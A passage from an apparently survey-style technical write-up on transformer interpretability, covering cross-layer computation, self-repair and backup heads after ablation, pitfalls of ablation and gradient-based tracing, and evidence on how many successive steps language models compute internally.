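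Ablating a single neuron cannot replace this test. Suppose a later component responds only when Q is at least 0.9, and one neuron performs all of layer 10's computation in the example. Ablating that neuron leaves Q at 0 in three of the cases and at 0.5 in the joint case, so the response disappears every time. Ablation removes both the neuron's direct contribution to the final sum and its input to the next layers. If the response survives, other components may have compensated for the loss. Ablating the neuron may also disturb other features that it helps to compute.

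### Evidence from language models

Many features grow gradually across layers, which first suggested that real models compute some features jointly. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers at once, find many features that strengthen and fade over a long stretch of layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this fits joint computation but would also occur if one layer produced the feature and the next amplified it. In the example above, both processes give 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Joint computation can also occur without gradual growth, as the two-neuron example shows.

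Two groups have stopped some layers in trained language models from receiving the output of the layer just before, though they did this for whole layers and not for single features. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models run faster by computing neighbouring layers at the same time. They grouped layers 4 to 29 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B into pairs and gave both layers in a pair the same input, which included the output of the previous pair. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.2 to 9.1. Groups of three performed worse. In a separate test, running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel raised perplexity to 9.3.

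An increase of almost half is modest for a change that removes 13 handoffs between layers without retraining. Deleting a layer hurt more than running two layers in parallel, so the second layer in a pair must contribute something useful even when it doesn't receive the first layer's output.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the size of the handoff directly in seven models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. If g_i is everything that layer i adds, from both attention and its MLP, the handoff from layer i to layer j is

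g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

For neighbouring layers in the finished models, the length of the handoff averaged between 0.52 and 0.80 times the length of the later layer's whole output. At the start of training, or in the earliest version available, these averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.43. The handoff can partly cancel the rest of the output, so these ratios are not shares of the output.

Kim and Lim then subtracted the handoff from the stream after the later layer, which leaves h + g_i(h) + g_j(h), the same sum that parallel layers produce. This multiplied perplexity by 2.3 to 218, depending on the model. In every model, subtracting a random vector of the same length did less damage, multiplying perplexity by 1.2 to 18.6.

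Their results suggest that neighbouring layers depend on each other much more than the Llama 2 results do. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layers, because Calvo González and colleagues left the first few and last few layers unchanged after finding that reordering early layers or the last two hurts performance. The models and test texts also differed. Both results are consistent with layers being "almost" parallel, since that description allows for a connection between layers without specifying its strength.

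Kim and Lim also found that pairs of layers with more similar activity tended to have weaker handoffs, with a correlation between −0.19 and −0.66 in each model. We would expect this if layers with similar activity often worked in parallel, but it would also happen if some layers changed the residual stream very little.

Measurements of whole layers don't isolate how a single feature is computed. A layer may compute some features jointly with its neighbour and use the neighbour's output to compute others, and the measured effect of the handoff combines both. Layer normalization also contributes to this effect, because anything the first layer writes changes the length of the residual stream vector and so rescales the second layer's input. Even if the model performs well when two layers run in parallel, they may be computing unrelated features. Good evidence for joint computation would require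 tracking one feature and showing that several layers write it and that it survives when only the handoffs between them are removed.

### Toy models and theory

Jointly computed features are easier to look for in small networks trained on known tasks. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 100 inputs, few of them active at once, to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each input x_i. The network had 50 neurons, split evenly between two MLPs. For every neuron and input, they multiplied how strongly the input affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. Individual functions used neurons in both MLPs, although each requires only one step.

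They then split the trained weights into components that add up to the original network, only a few of which are needed for any one input. These components also spanned both layers, and most corresponded to a single function, though some covered two. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports similar results with an improved method, including for a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three MLPs. In these deeper networks, the results varied with the random seed.

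The setup does not cleanly separate joint computation from amplification. The network reads x_i and writes its answer along the same direction, so anything the first MLP adds to the answer also changes the second MLP's input. If x_i is 1 and the first MLP adds 0.5, the second MLP receives 1.5.

Such networks may not compute in superposition at all. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) studied the version with a single MLP, which seemed to do better than 50 neurons should allow. They traced the advantage to noise in the residual stream that unintentionally mixed the inputs together in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared without that mixing. This weakens the toy models as examples of layers jointly computing more functions than they have neurons, but it doesn't undo the finding that functions spread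 over several layers.

Theory gives a cleaner example. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a single MLP that computes the AND of every pair of m features, up to a small error, using about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, while m^(2/3) is 100. This becomes cross-layer superposition if the neurons are spread across layers, with one part of the residual stream reserved for the inputs and another for the outputs. Each neuron can go in any layer because no neuron reads the output part, so none depends on another's result. The deep network computes exactly what the single MLP would, but many of the ANDs are only partial sums until the last of these neurons has written its output.

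This construction proves that cross-layer superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. It also sets no upper limit on how many features a group of layers can compute together. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for the cross-layer case. Existing bounds depend on the width of a single vector, and the survey explains that a cross-layer bound would first require defining a joint representation for several layers. One could stack the outputs of L layers, each of width d, into a vector with L · d entries, but later layers read only the sum of those outputs, which has d entries.

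## Redundant pathways and compensation after an ablation

Ablating an important component can have little effect because parallel routes remain. Later layers may also partly compensate for the ablation, which is called *self-repair*. In either case, someone tracing the computation may leave the component out.

### Direct and total effects

A *logit* is the model's score for one possible next token. A component's *direct effect* on a logit is what it contributes through the residual stream alone, with every other component held at its original output. If the component writes a vector c, its direct effect is

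(c · u) / S

where u is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix and S is the scaling factor of the final normalization. The *total effect* is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the component and let every later layer recompute. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 10 and a head contributes 3 of it. If researchers remove the head but freeze everything else, the logit falls to 7, so the direct effect is 3. If they let later layers respond, and one of them adds 2 more than before, the logit falls only to 9. The total effect is then 1, and the difference of 2 between the direct and total effects is the self-repair.

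The later layer may have acted as a backup, going from contributing 0 to contributing 2. Or it may have gone from −2 to 0, because it had been suppressing the head's contribution and had nothing left to suppress. The logit falls by 1 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the total effect.

Defining self-repair as direct effect minus total effect suits components that write straight to the output. A head that mainly supplies an intermediate feature can have a small direct effect and a large total effect, which makes the difference negative. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this definition and treats such cases as breakage in later layers.

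### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Over many such sentences, the logit for the correct name exceeded the logit for the other name by an average of 3.56. Three late heads, called *name movers*, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. But mean-ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

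Other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and named them *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, while others attended equally to both names or copied the wrong one. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this compensation, because it randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them.

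Compensation doesn't require dropout during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt (*resample ablation*) and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its heads. Late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the model's top prediction, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that prediction was ablated.

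For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts.

Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of The Pile, a collection of web pages, books and code. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

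### Where the repair comes from

Some of it needs no later component to respond at all. The final normalization divides the residual stream by S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and the smaller scaling factor S′ amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit as

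Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so shortening the stream by about 2% makes up for more than half of the loss.

Across many layers, self-repair restored about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda present this figure as a rough indication, because the fraction restored takes extreme values and they had to cap it between 0 and 100% on each token.

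Compensation can also come from components that suppress the right answer less after an ablation. *Negative name movers* in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes replacing the name movers' contribution to the input of two such heads. The heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John", so they no longer singled out the right answer for suppression. Some MLP neurons work similarly. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head on the tokens where it mattered most, and on more than 40% of them a single neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, they found that the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

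Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combine these sources in one equation:

H = D − R − B − N

When the ten strongest name-retrieving heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, on the same kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues used, the model made up for 0.97 logits of the heads' lost direct effect. The net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute accounted for 0.51 logits of that, released suppression for 0.32, and normalization for about 0.14.

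### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared ablations with a direct effect of 0.5 logits across six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits after compensation. One reason is that the smallest model had 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the largest. The OPT models showed a similar trend.

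In another experiment, heads with a direct effect of about 0.8 logits were removed, and some later heads were then frozen so that they could not respond to the removal. A negative total effect means that the ablation improved the output.

| Model | Direct effect | Total effect | With backup heads frozen | With backup and suppressing heads frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
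| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Backups still matter in the largest model, since freezing them raised the loss by 0.30 logits. But the direct effects of all its responding attention heads changed by a net of only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of these responses cancel each other out. The response is also spread across more heads. A single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12-billion-parameter model.

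Ablations may understate a component's importance less in larger models, but the remaining backups become harder to list. The evidence covers one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Is self-repair a learned mechanism?

Self-repair is a surprising result of training, because a deployed model never loses a head. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates sometimes break a component, which would favor networks that tolerate failures. Nobody has confirmed this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the Mary-and-John task steadily increased the self-repair of one name mover. Training can therefore strengthen self-repair, but perhaps only as a side effect of strengthening the whole circuit.

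Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but became more cautious after discovering the role of normalization. An ablation can produce internal activity that no real input would produce, so some apparent repair may just be odd behaviour under those conditions. Zero ablation is especially risky because it changes the norm of the residual stream the most.

*Iterative inference*, the idea that each layer improves a running guess at the next token, may explain some of the compensation after an ablation. On this view, if a head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can act on it. Some evidence supports this: backup heads start copying names when researchers feed them the stream that the name movers normally read. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that look for repeated sequences,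 so the idea can't cover every component.

Normalization does not fully explain the compensation either. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) fixed the normalization scaling factors at their original values before removing GPT-2's name movers. The known backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

Unfamiliar activity also probably doesn't explain all of the compensation, because something similar happens when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. OLMo 7B learns this pattern during training, since it was absent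 after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output in the input to the next layer, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the removed direction, as would be expected from self-repair. They caution that the effect of removal may have a separate cause. The GPT-2 models show no such correction between layers, although researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

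*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a hybrid image model with meaningless disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, so a general reaction to disturbance would not explain it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for an ablation are behaving as they always do. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They set the activity of these neurons with a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its original activity, at −1 it takes its value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. These values stay within the range that real statements produce,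 whereas setting a neuron's activity to zero may put it well outside that range.

They then measured the contribution E of later components to the verdict. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until λ falls below some threshold. Instead, 68 of the 81 components they tested responded approximately in a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at doses in between. For 52 of the components, γ was negative, so they contributed more as the original signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights and conclude that ablation only releases opposition that is already present. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This is far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, possibly because swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual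 stream, as removing a head does.

However, a straight line rules out only a sudden switch, not a dormant backup. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when λ is 0, as a backup would. The study also covers mainly one task. Still, most of the evidence suggests that self-repair is a by-product of interactions the model learned for ordinary use, and that normalization adds to it. There is little direct evidence that training selects for the ability to survive damage.

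### How redundancy misleads tracing

Redundancy can make ablation results misleading even without self-repair. Suppose routes A and B carry the same signal, and the output is 1 if either is active. Removing either route alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. Anyone who ablates only one route at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Gong and colleagues measured compensation in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found a larger gap in transformers trained on sequence tasks such as sorting, where ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from individual ablations.

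A *noising* experiment starts with the intact model and corrupts one route. A *denoising* experiment starts with both routes corrupted and restores one, which can reveal an OR relationship, where either route alone is enough to produce the behavior. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes which combinations of routes each method can recover.

| How A and B combine | Corrupt A only | Restore A only |
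| --- | --- | --- |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Sum | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

A tracer needs both noising and denoising, because noising misses components joined by an OR and denoising misses those joined by an AND. Even together, they don't show which components back each other up. A brute-force search for backups would have to ablate combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A model with 100 layers of 64 heads has more than 20 million pairs, and ablating pairs would still miss three routes joined by an OR.

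Wang and colleagues ran into this when they tested whether their 26-head circuit was complete. A complete circuit should behave like the full model when any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Tests that removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads suggested that the circuit was complete. A search for the worst case then found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

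### When gradients miss a cause

Researchers often avoid running thousands of ablations by estimating their effects from a gradient, a method called *attribution patching*. If a component's activity would change from a to a′, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

where y is the output. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The estimate is exact only if the output responds in a straight line, and it fails when an effect *saturates*, meaning that more activity no longer changes the output. If y is the smaller of 1 and a + b, and both a and b are 1, the gradient is zero for each of them even though removing both takes y from 1 to 0.

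Attention can hide redundancy in the same way. Suppose two token positions contain the same information and a head gives each half of its attention. Raising the attention score of one position takes attention from the other, so the head still copies the same information and the gradient with respect to each score is zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient is also close to zero when the positions contain similar but not identical information.

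In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in measured effects. The estimates also tended to be about twice as large as those effects, so curvature can make an estimate too large as well as too small. Ye found a rank correlation of 0.72 between gradient scores and causal importance for reversing sequences, but only 0.27 for sorting them.

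### Remedies and their limits

Measuring direct effects avoids self-repair because downstream components can't change in response to the ablation. But it misses components that write intermediate features. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were close to zero. Direct effects also count a component's output in full even when a later layer reliably erases it.

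Ablating sets of components can reveal backups if researchers have a way to choose the sets. Gong and colleagues start with a known set, such as the name movers, and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows once that set is ablated. This takes two extra runs per head. Their method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient method applied to the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

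The method depends on choosing the right starting set. With other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. On a wider range of circuits, the scores correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Some methods that decompose a network's weights search directly for the most damaging combination of parts to ablate.

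Other work corrects the gradients. When a query or key changes, *AtP∗* (2024) recomputes attention exactly, which corrects the error caused by saturated attention. It also blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, so that a component's direct effect can't cancel its indirect effects in every estimate. In Pythia-12B, this recovered neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a term for curvature. Applying it to the 7 to 19% of components with the least reliable estimates cut the median error by 10 to 30%. Neither a gradient nor a curvature term detects a cause where the output is completely flat, as in the example with a + b.

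Even an exact experiment doesn't isolate one component's effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard measure of that effect also includes the component's interactions with the rest of the model, and that attempts to remove them fail in predictable ways. If either of two routes, A or B, is enough to produce an output, the effect of A is 0 while B is active and 1 while B is inactive. Both numbers are correct, so a measured effect has a clear meaning only if researchers specify what else was active.

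## How many successive steps models actually take

A transformer with 100 layers has 200 sublayers, and each can build on the results of the ones before it, so a computation could have up to 200 successive steps. But the model could instead reach a rough answer in a few steps and use the remaining layers to adjust it. A researcher would then need to find only a few intermediate results and could treat long runs of layers as a single unit. If most layers add a new step, an explanation that leaves out any one of them could be wrong.

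Iterative inference, mentioned earlier as a possible cause of self-repair, is the idea that layers mostly adjust a running guess. In its stricter form, each layer moves the residual stream in a direction that lowers the model's prediction error.

### Reading the guess at each layer

If there is a running guess, it should be readable before the last layer. The *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix W_U to the stream after layer l:

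softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In early layers the logit lens is often unreliable, possibly because of feature drift. The *tuned lens*, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), therefore learns a matrix A_l and an offset b_l for each layer:

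softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training chooses them so that the lens matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third for the final prediction. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early guesses. Function words and punctuation reached the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top within the first half of the network, and later layers chose between them.

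Some of this could come from the lens, since a lens trained to match the output will favor common tokens wherever it can extract little else from the stream. But one of their experiments did not use the lens. They copied the stream vector from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question at the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. At a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative", and the switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

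A more serious weakness for tracing is that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues reported this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 report from Anthropic. The lens's guess can therefore appear to improve smoothly even when the model takes separate steps.

### Deleting and swapping layers

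If neighbouring layers make similar small adjustments, a model should still work reasonably well after losing one of them or running two in the wrong order. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested both changes on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, using a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. The tuned lens study had also found that only the first layer was crucial.

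Lad and colleagues suggest that inference has four stages. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, attending mostly to the previous few tokens. The next layers build features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction, as measured by the logit lens. From about the midpoint, many neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the prediction begins to approach its final form. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and expect the progression to vary from token to token.

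Averages like these can hide rare but necessary computation. Suppose a layer computes a step that 3% of tokens need and does nothing for the rest. Deleting the layer would leave 97% of predictions unchanged, even though the other 3% depend on it. Self-repair can also hide such computation.

### Skipping a layer and measuring the others

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for dependence between layers more directly. They ran a prompt and recorded what every layer added to the stream. Then they ran it again without layer s and measured how much the contribution of each later layer l had changed:

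‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Here c_l is the layer's original contribution and c′_l is its contribution when the earlier layer is skipped. If layer 40 normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer 10 is skipped, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. They took the highest score over all token positions and prompts because averaging would obscure computations that happen only occasionally.

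In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, skipping a layer in the first half changed the outputs of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token. The researchers also skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on later positions, where most layers in the second half had almost no effect. They conclude that late layers mainly refine the current prediction and rarely compute results for other layers to reuse. The 126-layer Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern.

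Harder problems did not seem to use more depth. For each problem, the researchers computed a depth score,

d = Σ_l l · e_l / Σ_l e_l

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. The score rises when later layers matter more. It did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine.

They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model takes smaller steps instead of adding new ones. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

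The main skipping results use only ten maths problems, and the study includes exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers seemed to work independently until about layer 40, after which the model drew on all of them. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipping and pruning repeatedly found maths to be an exception. One team removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but its maths performance fell.

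Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They defined *effective depth* as the point where a model stops composing features and starts refining its prediction, and located it in three ways. The first is the layer where contributions switch from mostly opposing the residual stream to mostly reinforcing it. The other two compare the logit lens prediction at each layer with the model's final prediction. One is the layer where the gap between them falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where their top five tokens begin to overlap substantially. The table gives each point as a share of the model's layers, measured on grade-school maths problems.

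| Model | Layers | Starts reinforcing | Gap halves | Top tokens overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that the share stays roughly constant as models grow, and that neither harder problems nor training for long written reasoning increases it. For tracing, the number of layers matters more than the share. By the first measure, that number rises from 21 in the smallest model to 47 in the largest, and by the last measure almost every layer comes before the turning point. A fixed depth is not evidence of a short computation, because a model that always uses the same 47 layers could still be running a long one.

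Protein models behave similarly. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the skipping test on 26 transformers from seven families trained on protein sequences. In most families, late layers had little effect on later computation, and this pattern was usually clearer in larger models. In ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest ones.

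The harder-problem results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that nouns settle later than function words, because one compares problems and the other compares tokens. Any problem can contain both easy and hard tokens to predict, and the depth score combines effects across many tokens.

### Two-hop questions

Evidence for successive steps comes mostly from prompts that require an unstated intermediate fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or used a direct association it had learned between Dallas and Austin.

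The researchers' attribution graph, which shows the direct effects between features on one prompt, contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The researchers tested this by inhibiting groups of features in the model itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened those for saying a capital but had little effect on the Texas features.

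The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model therefore uses the intermediate step in this case, though it also has a shortcut.

The steps may not occur so neatly in order on other questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines correct answers to questions with two to four hops, using Patchscopes, a method that inserts a stream vector into a second prompt so that the model puts the vector's content into words. On four-hop questions in a Llama 3 model, the final answer was first readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate entity only around layer 19. However, the same intermediate was readable by about layer 6 at the last token of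 the question's subject. The model may have computed it there and never needed to copy it to the last token. The result is strong evidence against the model working through the hops in order at a single position, but weaker evidence against intermediate steps in general.

### Planning ahead

A rhyming poem requires a different sort of intermediate result. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for a new word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

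"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the model sometimes improvises or the feature dictionary is missing some planned words. Attention can carry a plan to later tokens, but only into layers after the one that computed it, so the chain of steps must still fit within the model's depth. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model processes each new token starting from the first layer.

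Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to produce it, from *backward planning*, in which that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. An example of backward planning is correctly choosing "an" rather than "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is", which requires the model to already represent "accountant".

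The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an" when it was correct, and only the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word even in models that often failed. When they multiplied these features' activity by five, the 4B and 8B models chose "an" far more often.

To test whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly or through later features, the researchers boosted it again while freezing all other features. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the planned word works largely through later features for saying "a" or "an", which makes this a chain of at least two steps.

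Couplets gave weaker results. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its rhyming features represented sounds, and near the end of the second line it retrieved the sound it needed from the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced these features with those for another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not set it up any better than the original words had. The models planned forward but, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed little backward planning. The study covers one model family, up to 14 billion parameters, so it can't show how far the trend continues.

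### Successive steps in later layers

The 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues tests unspoken intermediates on a larger scale. Their *Jacobian lens* replaces h_l in the logit lens with J_l h_l, where

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at layer l and position t affects the final stream at the same or a later position t′. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at every layer, which represents the model's general readiness to output that word now or later. They can then exchange one concept for another by swapping the amounts of the stream along two such directions.

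On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This makes it unlikely that the "spider" direction simply contained the answer.

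Opus 4.5 also correctly computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The first intermediate result, 21, ranked first in the lens readout at about 71% of the model's depth. The second, 42, did so about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Copying activity between prompts confirmed that these depths matter causally, so at least in this model, layers well past the midpoint can build on one another.

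Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each position in a band of middle layers, excluding those for words the model was about to output. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little, and scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions stayed about the same. But with the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. A test on ordinary text alone would have suggested that the model hardly needed the removed information.

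The ablation hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This may partly explain why Csordás and colleagues saw so little dependence between late layers. Published solutions to grade-school maths problems spell out the intermediate results, so a model reading them has less to compute internally. This explanation wouldn't account for their result on questions that combine several facts.

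Their score also depends on the lengths of whole vectors, which may be a poor guide to what affects the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues split representations of intermediate concepts into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. A small change to a later layer's contribution could therefore carry an essential result.

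### Counting steps in a graph

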